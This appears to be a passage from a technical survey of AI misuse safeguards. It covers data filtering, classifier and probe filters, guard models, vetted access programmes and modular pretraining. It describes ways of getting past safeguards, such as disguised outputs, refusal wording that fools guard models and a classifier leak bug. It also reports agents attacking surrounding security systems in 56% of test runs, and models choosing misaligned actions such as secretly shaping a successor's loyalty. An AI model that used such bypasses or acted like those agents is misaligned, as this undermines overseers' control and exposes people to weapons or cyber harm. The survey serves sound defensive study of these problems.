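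| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | 0.15 million, on top of filtering |
| Token filtering | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | Not tested |
| Filtering with suppression | Not tested | 2.09 million |

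Suppression made the filtered model about 20 times harder to restore, compared with three times in a model one-ninth the size. Restoring it still took only two million tokens, roughly the text of twenty books. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model also did no worse on medical questions than one trained with token filtering. Suppression damaged the model's ability in biology somewhat more than filtering alone. If its effect keeps growing with model size, suppression could become a serious obstacle in large models, but nobody has tested it on one.

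### Why this matters most for open weights

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer count on external filters or account checks, so it has to rely on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Companies already filter dangerous knowledge out of training data. OpenAI said it reused GPT-4o's filters to remove hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, from the data for its open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mention such filtering explains precisely what it removed or how it tested the result. Outsiders therefore have to test the released model, preferably after trying to retrain it.

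Two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, were also trained without viral data. The protein study suggests this is weak protection on its own, because these models are small and anyone can download viral sequences. Filtering is more promising for a general language model if the missing knowledge is scattered through technical papers and takes an expert to collect.

The protein study also found that removing one family of viruses from the training data had little effect on the models' performance on other families, which implies that the models need data on a particular family to become good at it. Governments and journals could therefore make filtering stronger by restricting access to new data on the most dangerous viruses, since attackers would have less to retrain with. Sequences that are already public would remain available, however.

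A filtered open-weight model is still safer than an unfiltered one in the hands of people who only write prompts, who are probably the large majority of would-be misusers. They would have to learn to restore the missing knowledge or find a copy of the model in which someone else has restored it. The second possibility is more worrying, because one capable person can upload a restored copy for everybody.

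### What honest researchers lose

Filtering can't distinguish between a vaccine researcher and a terrorist. Anthropic calls it "a blunt instrument" because it gives every user the same model with the same gaps. (A model with removable modules could avoid this by keeping the knowledge for some users.)

Chen and colleagues varied how much text their filter removed and found that aggressive settings mainly cost the model ordinary chemistry and biology. They could avoid any significant loss elsewhere by choosing a moderate setting, but then the filter did less. The model's score on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed a third of what the model knew beyond guessing:

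*(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%*

*Deep Ignorance* removed much more with no visible loss of general ability, but its tests of that ability left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. The people most affected by the filtering, such as virologists, might therefore notice a large loss that the paper's scores don't reflect.

An honest laboratory could fine-tune an open-weight model on the missing literature more easily than an attacker could, because it already has the papers and the experts. The fine-tuned model may be worse than one that learned the subject during pretraining. In the protein models, restoring performance on viral proteins slightly reduced performance on other proteins.

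Software security is a harder case than biology because, as with the React exploit, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) made models worse at predicting cybersecurity papers by filtering such papers out of the training data. But a model that predicts these papers poorly may still be able to attack a server, and an agent can test its attempts and learn from the errors.

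A model that knows nothing about a subject still needs to respond sensibly to questions about it. Rathi and Radford's models sometimes answered medical questions with confident nonsense, such as describing a bone cyst as a type of bacteria. The models could still learn to refuse such questions. After training on examples, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused ordinary requests no more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

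### Filtering behaviours as well as facts

Developers might also want to remove text that teaches a model to deceive people or resist shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering works as well for this. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees those documents is unlikely to work it out, but insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. In earlier experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

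In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of leaving out text about AI. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Across the scenarios, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text cut this to 31%.

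Adding text worked much better. When the researchers kept the original documents and added synthetic ones about AI systems behaving well, making up about 1% of the total, the rate fell to 9%. On questions that the synthetic documents didn't cover, it fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after ordinary post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

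One result supports the view that exposure to bad behaviour can help. A model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI did worse at first, but after post-training it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. All these figures come from multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer may behave differently as an agent on a long task.

Filtering examples out of post-training data has a similarly uncertain effect. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI reads the data before training and predicts which failures the data might cause. Removing the flagged examples usually improved the trained models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

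Some knowledge that would help a misaligned system is factual, such as how a company's monitoring works or which tricks have fooled it before. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers on effective strategies for scheming and sabotage from the training data, though they did not test this. The evidence on filtering facts supports this proposal more than it supports trying to filter out dishonesty in general. But removing these papers would make the model less useful for research on preventing sabotage, and an agent with access to the web or the company's files could still find the information.

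## Building and tuning filters outside the model

A developer can leave dangerous knowledge in a model instead of removing it, and filter what passes between the model and its users. A filter is easier to correct than a training set, but it has to run on every exchange, and most of the people it blocks may be innocent.

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of building such a filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute.

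### Writing the policy and the examples

The developer first writes down what the filter should block. Anthropic calls this policy a constitution, and the published sample covers chemical weapons. It forbids help with obtaining, producing or weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The list of permitted subjects is much longer and includes common medicines, school chemistry and water purification. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because other safeguards are meant to handle those.

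The permitted list also helps the filter catch attacks, because a filter that reliably gives school chemistry a low score can use a stricter threshold without blocking more harmless requests. Adding examples based on the list improved detection by more than 40%.

The developer then needs many labelled examples. Anthropic has language models write most of them. A model trained to help with anything writes requests on each subject in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes refusals. Software translates and rephrases the results and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Poor examples can make the filter worse. Sharma and colleagues left out one batch of automatically generated attacks when training their improved version because the supposedly harmless examples in it were too close to the forbidden subjects.

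Anthropic paid contractors for extra harmless examples instead of using customers' conversations. Google DeepMind trained filters against cyber misuse of its Gemini models partly on users' requests, after removing personal data, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Real requests reflect what people ask, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that more realistic data would improve their own filter. But using real requests reduces users' privacy somewhat, because a question about a rare illness or an unreleased product can identify its author even without a name.

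### Training the classifier and setting its threshold

Anthropic's 2025 design used two classifiers, both made by fine-tuning a small language model. An input classifier checked the user's request. An output classifier checked the answer as the main model generated it, and after every token estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed the threshold, the system stopped the answer. Users could still read the text that had already appeared, which included harmful information in about 1.2% of test attacks.

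The classifiers worked best when Anthropic started from a model that had only been pretrained. Sharma and colleagues suspect that refusal training affects what a finished assistant treats as harmful, even when it is used as a classifier. For example, it may treat every mention of explosives as dangerous when the policy covers only chemical weapons.

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest users. Anthropic first set limits on false positives, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. On long conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate. The limit for single questions was 5%.

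Kramár and colleagues chose a threshold by giving each kind of error a weight and minimising the weighted average. They gave the false-positive rate on ordinary requests a weight of 50 and the share of attacks missed a weight of 5, so lowering the threshold was worthwhile only if it caught at least ten more percentage points of attacks for each percentage point of false alarms it added. When they scored the finished filters, they gave false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of only 2, because they were willing to inconvenience security professionals much more than everyone else.

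### What the 2025 version achieved

Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get ten forbidden questions answered. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests to Claude, too many for a commercial product.

An improved version was much more practical. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% with the filters on. The researchers had discarded prompts that failed to get harmful answers even from a model without safeguards, so the 86% is not the success rate of a typical attack. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), an increase that was not statistically significant.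 They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The company then invited the public to attack a filtered model for a week. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system held out for five days. Four participants then got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was good enough, and a real attacker would not have one. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set them off and fix weaknesses.

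In the earlier contest, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Developers therefore have to test the whole system, not just the classifier's scores.

### Reading the answer together with the request

The 2025 output classifier checked the model's answer without the question. A list of quantities and temperatures could be a recipe for almost anything, and attackers learned to get answers that looked harmless on their own. Such disguises can make the model much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured two that lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. But the loss varied, and a better disguise might reduce the model's capability less.

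The 2026 design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found serious weaknesses in it about half as often as in the older pair of classifiers, but it took 50% more compute to run because a larger model had to read the answers.

A two-stage cascade reduces this cost. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which makes the final decision. The cheap classifier can raise many false alarms, since an alarm only triggers another check. In Anthropic's cascade, the second stage cost about three times as much per exchange as the first and saw about 10% of the traffic. If the first stage costs 1 unit per exchange, then:

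*average cost = 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 units*

*first stage's share = 1 / 1.3 ≈ 77%*

Running the second-stage classifier on everything would take 3 units of compute, so the cascade saves more than half. Most of the compute it still uses goes to the first stage, which reads everything. Reducing the second stage's compute would save little, so Anthropic looked for a first stage that needs less.

### Probes as filters

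A probe costs almost nothing because the main model has already computed the activations it reads. For each token *t*, Anthropic's probe calculates a score and turns it into a probability:

*zₜ = w · aₜ + b*

*probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))*

Here *aₜ* is the list of activations from all the model's layers at that token. Training sets *b* and the weights *w*, which determine how much each activation counts. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

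One alarming word can raise the score by accident, as when a novelist names a poison. During training, the probe therefore uses the average score over the last 16 tokens. In live use it keeps a running average, which is easier to store:

*new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous average*

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores fade.

Training is also difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several innocent sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score them as harmful. Anthropic's method weights each token in proportion to *e* raised to the power of its smoothed score. The probe then receives almost no penalty for giving an innocent opening a low score, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Smoothing and weighting together worked better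 than either alone.

Attacks are harder to detect accurately in very long inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that a simple probe that averaged over the whole input missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks in very long inputs, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The version they chose averages scores over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless inputs.

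In Anthropic's final design, a probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines both scores:

*final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

The combination performed better than either the probe or the classifier alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes. It also uses much less compute. If the probe's compute is counted as zero and the second stage still uses 3 units, the average is 0.055 × 3 = 0.165 units, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

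Probes have practical drawbacks. Each is trained on one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than its separate classifiers did. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) adds that checking every token is practical only if the probe runs inside the software that serves the model. An organisation that rents a closed model usually can't install one, so it has to filter the text instead.

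### How much the testing proves

Anthropic tested each design by paying people to break it. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Cost relative to the 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | Share of live traffic refused |
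|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

In about 1,700 hours of testing, no attack on the final design got all eight questions answered at that level of detail. But testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the designs with confidence. In the comparison with the 2025 design, the exchange classifier received about a quarter of the two designs' queries. If both were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. For the final design, the same calculation gives about 15%.

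Even those figures depend on treating every query as an independent attempt, though one skilled tester may send thousands while refining a single idea. The test conditions also changed. Participants attacking the two newest designs received sample questions and marking schemes, which should have made their work easier, so the counts may understate the improvement. However, experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's paper reports this only in a footnote.

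The evidence on cost is much stronger. If the 2025 design still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new one would add less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points in the earlier paper, but when they measured the 2025 design on live traffic, it refused only 0.073%.

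### Why most flags can be false

The 0.05% is the share of all exchanges that the final design flagged, rightly or wrongly, during a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even at that low rate, nearly every flag could be a mistake, because harmful requests are rare.

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges and one in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. That makes 100 harmful exchanges. A filter with 95% recall catches 95 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 of the harmless ones:

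*share of flags that are correct = 95 / (95 + 5,000) ≈ 1.9%*

About 98% of the flagged users have done nothing wrong. Perfect recall would barely change this, since it would add only five correct flags. To make half the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about one in 100,000. The result also depends on who uses the service. If one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, about two thirds of the same filter's flags would be correct.

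False alarms may still be worth accepting. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, Kramár and colleagues' weights of 50 and 5 would make one missed attack count as much as about 10,000 false alarms on ordinary requests. That ratio seems reasonable when the harm is help with a nerve agent, but far too high when it is a rude poem. A developer can set the threshold more sensibly after estimating how common the harm is and how bad one failure would be.

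### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to block the request or stop the answer. Most blocked users are probably innocent, so the message shouldn't accuse them, and a single flag is poor grounds for closing an account. Repeated flags are better evidence, but a toxicologist may set off the filter every day for the same innocent reason.

A developer can instead use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model. This still gives an honest user some help but limits an attacker to what the weaker model can provide. It works well if the weaker model is good enough for ordinary questions but can't do the dangerous task. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes another option, in which a flag prompts the system to steer the model towards a safe response partway through its answer.

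Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, but they are slow. At five minutes each, the 5,095 flags in the example would take about 425 hours. Users won't wait for that, so review is more useful for investigating accounts than for deciding whether to answer. It also intrudes more on privacy than automatic filtering, because staff would read about 5,000 conversations between innocent people and a chatbot. Reviewing only accounts with several flags, and showing reviewers only the relevant passages, would reduce how much they read.

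The developer must also decide what happens when the filter fails. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source tool for running probes on live models. If a probe takes too long, the operator can let the request through (fail-open) or block it (fail-closed). A fail-open filter gives attackers a reason to overload it, while a fail-closed one can take the whole product offline. Failing closed is usually better for a weapons filter, but a shop that filters off-topic questions would probably prefer to fail open. The tool can also run a probe in the background, which adds no delay but may flag a problem only after the user has the answer.

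All these measurements concern misuse. Sharma and colleagues say that a new constitution could adapt their method to misaligned behaviour, but they tested it only on a chatbot answering set questions, not on an agent, whose actions would also need checking.

### Open guard models and their shortcuts

An organisation that can't afford to train its own filter can download a guard model, which is a language model trained to label requests and answers as harmful or harmless. Well-known examples include Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. Guard models are convenient, but they come with any mistakes they learned from their training data.

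Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that many guard models treat refusal wording as a sign that an answer is safe. An answer can contain an apology and still give dangerous instructions, so guards should judge safety separately from refusal wording. They tested nine guards from six families by adding a short refusal to harmful answers and leaving everything else unchanged.

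WildGuard was among the worst affected. It originally caught 67% of the harmful answers in one test, but adding a refusal switched its label to harmless on 38% of all the answers, so its recall fell to about 30%. Adding neutral sentences instead had almost no effect. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard showed the same weakness to varying degrees, and smaller versions were generally worse than larger ones from the same family.

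The likely cause is how developers build the training data. They often get harmless answers from models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without it. In WildGuard's training data, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled harmless. A guard could therefore get all of those examples right by recognising refusals, without learning what makes an answer dangerous.

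Two guards trained on the Aegis2 dataset, or on data derived from it, were hardly affected. Aegis2's creators had added 5,200 safe answers of other kinds, such as explanations of a danger or offers of different help. Anthropic's practice of removing refusals from its generated examples should also make the shortcut harder to learn, though Feng and colleagues did not test Anthropic's classifiers. They partly repaired existing guards by switching off a small number of internal components, which cut the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% with little effect on normal performance.

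Anyone adopting a guard model can run a similar check by changing an answer's tone but not its content and seeing whether the label changes. A model with this problem can still score well on a standard benchmark if the benchmark includes few harmful answers that contain refusals.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that needs less compute and no guard model. Before a model starts its answer, it assigns a probability to every possible first token. The filter compares 500 of these probabilities with the patterns that known harmful requests produce, and blocks the request if they are close enough. A pattern found in one model also worked on others. But the signal comes from the main model's safety training, so the filter may be weakest where that training is weak.

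### Who gets blocked by mistake

Lee and colleagues also show that a defence can stop attacks but make the product unusable. On one older Llama model, two existing defences reduced harmful answers but raised the number of refusals on 500 ordinary exam questions from 1 to 372 with one defence and 393 with the other.

Modern filters do much better on average, but their mistakes mainly affect experts. Anthropic's improved 2025 filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of basic chemistry questions and 26% of expert-level ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, but 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security.

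If chemists send one request in 1,000, a filter could block half of their requests and still have an overall block rate of 0.05%. A developer should therefore publish block rates for the professions most likely to be affected. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer mistakes on expert questions at the same level of protection, so some of the problem comes from using small models. The rest comes from the policy and the threshold, which a company can change quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false positives.

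### Who writes the policy

In these cases, the company that sells the model also decides what its filter blocks. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution with advice from colleagues who specialise in weapons risks, and Google DeepMind relied on security experts to label its examples. Users had no formal part in either decision.

Chemical weapons are a relatively easy case because governments have agreed on a list of the most dangerous substances, and Anthropic's sample policy refers to that list. No treaty lists the exploits that a security engineer may ask for. Two companies could reasonably disagree about which ones to allow, and each has commercial reasons to worry about both losing customers and causing harm.

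Publishing the policy lets outsiders object to it. Anthropic's 2025 input classifier also blocked any attempt to agree on a code with the model, whatever the code was for. That rule prevents one way of hiding requests, but it also affects people who set puzzles or teach cryptography. Companies have some reason to keep details private, since attackers can read the policy too, and Sharma and colleagues left some out. But a company can publish the forbidden subjects and the error rates without the thresholds.

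A written policy also describes only how a filter is meant to behave. The classifier blocked a quarter of expert chemistry questions, although nothing in Anthropic's constitution required it to. Outside reviewers therefore need to test the filter as well as read its rules, and blocked users need a way to appeal to someone who can change the filter or grant an exception.

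## Deciding who gets which capabilities

Access control lets a developer make exceptions to its safeguards for some users without loosening them for everyone else. A toxicologist who keeps setting off a chemical-weapons filter needs such an exception, and so does a security engineer whose request for an exploit looks just like an attacker's. The developer has to decide whom to trust, and a trusted customer may turn out to be dishonest or careless with a password.

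### From structured access to trusted access

In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described an option between publishing a model and keeping it secret. A developer can run the model on its own computers and let people use it over the internet. Users get much of the benefit of the model but can't copy or retrain it, and the developer can restrict what they do with it.

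A chatbot with the same safeguards for every user is a simple form of structured access. The programmes of 2026 add different rules for different users. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Restrictions meant to stop attackers had got in the way of honest security work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

By April OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who uses the most sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Anthropic was more selective, giving about 40 organisations access to its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*.

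### How OpenAI's programme works

The developer starts by dividing its users into levels and deciding what each level may do. In May 2026 OpenAI had three levels: GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards, the same model with looser filters for vetted defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialists who attack systems with the owner's permission. In August the two vetted levels became Daybreak Blue, for work such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins, and Daybreak Red, for advanced work such as developing exploits.

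OpenAI then checks who the applicants are and what they want to do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, restrictions to approved uses and legal attestations among its controls. Identity is easier to check than intent, because a passport and an employer's letter can show that someone works in security but not what that person will do with an exploit. A false attestation puts the customer in legal trouble, which will probably worry a company more than a criminal using a stolen name.

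Vetted accounts are also targets for theft, so OpenAI has tightened its sign-in rules. From June, individuals who used its most permissive models had to turn on stronger account security. From September, every individual Daybreak account needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the user's identity to the genuine website. A fake login page can collect a password but gets nothing useful from the key. Organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in systems resist phishing.

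After approving a customer, the developer relaxes the safeguards. In August, OpenAI measured the effect using requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits or bypassing a login.

| Level | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

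Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removes only the filters outside the model. GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refuses most of these requests, and OpenAI had to train another model to change that. The test is a poor measure of Blue's value for everyday defence. In the React example, looser filters were enough for the security engineer to get a working exploit for a test server.

One of OpenAI's sample requests shows how much the top level allows. It asks for a Mac program that decrypts the browser's cookies without triggering the system's permission prompts. Models at the standard and Blue levels refused, as did even GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A tester could use such a program to show a client what an intruder might take, but it could also let a thief get into people's accounts. In May, OpenAI had said its safeguards would still block credential theft for approved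 defenders. At the Red level, it now relies heavily on the customer having permission.

The top level of access now also provides added capabilities, as well as fewer refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, but it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some attacks as well. In November it added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, approval for Red is enough for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber has a further requirement. Because customers who pass the vetting gain these capabilities, a mistake in the vetting matters more.

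After granting access, the developer monitors how customers use it. Software has to do most of the monitoring because there is too much text for people to read. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO alone has used as many as 300 billion tokens in a month, which is 225 billion words at three quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute for 160 hours a month would read 2.4 million words, so reading everything would take more than 90,000 people. Much of the text is probably repeated, but reading even 1% of it would take about 900 people.

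If monitoring finds abuse, the developer can revoke access or, as OpenAI does with high-risk accounts, make the model refuse more requests. But revoking access only stops future answers, so an exploit the customer already saved will work until the owners of the affected systems fix the flaw.

### Honest users and misbehaving agents

Vetting users does not make the model behave better, and relaxing safeguards for them can leave less to stop it from misbehaving. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test based on the Hugging Face breach. Researchers gave agents very hard exploit tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried.

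The 56% isn't an estimate for Daybreak Blue customers, who don't necessarily run GPT-5.6 Sol under those conditions. But OpenAI warns that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misalignment as well as misuse. It advises customers to run the models in isolated environments and specify which systems are in scope. It also strongly encourages, but does not require, them to have software review the agent's actions. Even an approved company with honest intentions may therefore be dangerous if it isolates the models poorly.

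### Does vetting reduce misuse?

By September, Daybreak had thousands of users across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Some have used the models to find and fix serious flaws, so the programme clearly helps defenders, but this isn't evidence that it keeps attackers out.

There is good evidence that the access levels differ. Someone who asks directly for advanced help gets it 95% of the time with GPT-5.6-Cyber and almost never without approval. But attackers can also use jailbreaks. On OpenAI's collection of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests, and OpenAI raised this to 91.5% with Astra. If a jailbreak works at the standard level, an attacker can skip the vetting, so an access programme depends on the strength of the safeguards for everyone outside it.

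There is much less evidence that the vetting separates honest applicants from dishonest ones. In its main announcements about the programme from February to September 2026, OpenAI reported enrolment figures, test scores and flaws found, but not how many applicants it turned down, how many accounts it closed or whether anyone traced an attack to an approved user. Even a low rate of abuse among approved users would be weak evidence that the vetting works, since most of them would have been honest without it and attackers may have gone elsewhere.

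A developer could test its vetting much as it tests a filter, by paying people to apply with false identities and invented jobs. The share of them who got in would correspond to a filter's miss rate, and the share of genuine defenders who were turned away or gave up waiting would correspond to its false alarm rate. If the developer published both rates, outsiders would learn far more about the vetting than they do from the number of members.

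### Biology

OpenAI has taken a similar approach to biology. In August 2025, it introduced a special access programme with GPT-5 that offered vetted institutions a less restricted model for life science research, such as biodefence. OpenAI considered each applicant's purpose and its safety and security controls. Approved users could get detailed answers to dual-use questions, though the model was still supposed to refuse help with weapons.

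Vetting is easier in biology in some ways because official checks already exist. Many countries require official approval for laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens, and the United States also screens the individuals who handle them. A developer can ask for that paperwork instead of inventing its own test of trustworthiness. But many legitimate researchers, such as those who study viruses only on a computer, never need such approval and so would have no paperwork to show.

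Mistakes are also harder to repair in biology. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about an exploit, but there is no comparably quick fix for people exposed to a new virus. A biology programme should therefore be slower to approve people than a security programme, even though this will delay more legitimate research.

A person with official approval can still be an attacker. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, though a later review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone was not conclusive. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed almost any check that an AI company could make.

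### Several capability profiles from one training run

In all these programmes, refusals and filters separate the access levels, but everyone uses the same model, which still contains the knowledge. A stronger approach would give each group a model with its own capability profile, meaning the set of capabilities allowed for a given user or deployment. A developer could do this by filtering the training data, but would have to train a separate model for each profile.

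Roland and colleagues published a cheaper method in July 2026, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a block of weights called an MLP, or multilayer perceptron. GRAM keeps a large MLP as the core and adds a small one beside it for each restricted subject. The output of this part of the layer is:

*output = m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h)*

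Here *h* is the list of activations entering the layer. *E₁* is the core, and *E₂* to *Eₙ* are the modules for the restricted subjects. Each *m* is a switch set to 1 or 0, and *m₁* is always 1. To give a customer virology but not cybersecurity, the developer sets the virology switch to 1 and the cybersecurity switch to 0 in every layer.

This works only if each module has learned its own subject and the rest of the network has learned little of it. Training adjusts weights by calculating gradients, which show how each weight should change to improve the model's predictions. GRAM controls which weights receive these changes, according to the label on the text:

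- On general text, the core is on and the shared weights learn. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too, which gets the core used to working with modules attached.
- On text about a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module are on. The module always learns, but the shared weights learn only some of the time.

In the main experiment, the second "some of the time" was half the time. A higher fraction makes the model better at the restricted subject but leaves more of that knowledge in the shared weights, where no switch can remove it. Unlike perfect filtering, this method doesn't guarantee that the core lacks the restricted knowledge, so the developer has to measure how much it picked up.

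### What the modules achieved

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. Roland and colleagues trained them on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49 million parameters.

They expressed the results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with an ordinary one trained on everything:

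*compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to match this model's score ÷ its full training*

A model with a ratio of 0.6 on virology predicts virology papers only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. A good method keeps the ratio near 1 for permitted subjects and makes it as low as possible for the others.

GRAM did about as well as data filtering on both counts. The experiment had five profiles, one with no restricted subject and four with one subject each. Filtering needed five training runs to produce them, while GRAM needed one. The gap could be larger, since four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations and filtering would need a run for each. With all four modules on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone.

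Roland and colleagues also tested a simpler method. They trained a model on general text only, then used low-rank adaptation to add a small adapter for each subject. The adapters matched GRAM when used one at a time but generally got worse when combined. A developer that needs only a few separate profiles might reasonably choose adapters, since most engineers already know how to use them.

GRAM had a clearer advantage when labels were missing. With half the training text unlabelled, its compute ratio on the forbidden subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. This is probably for the same reason that selective gradient masking tolerates labelling mistakes. A ratio of 0.60 is still far from zero, but it doesn't measure how much dangerous knowledge remains, because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English.

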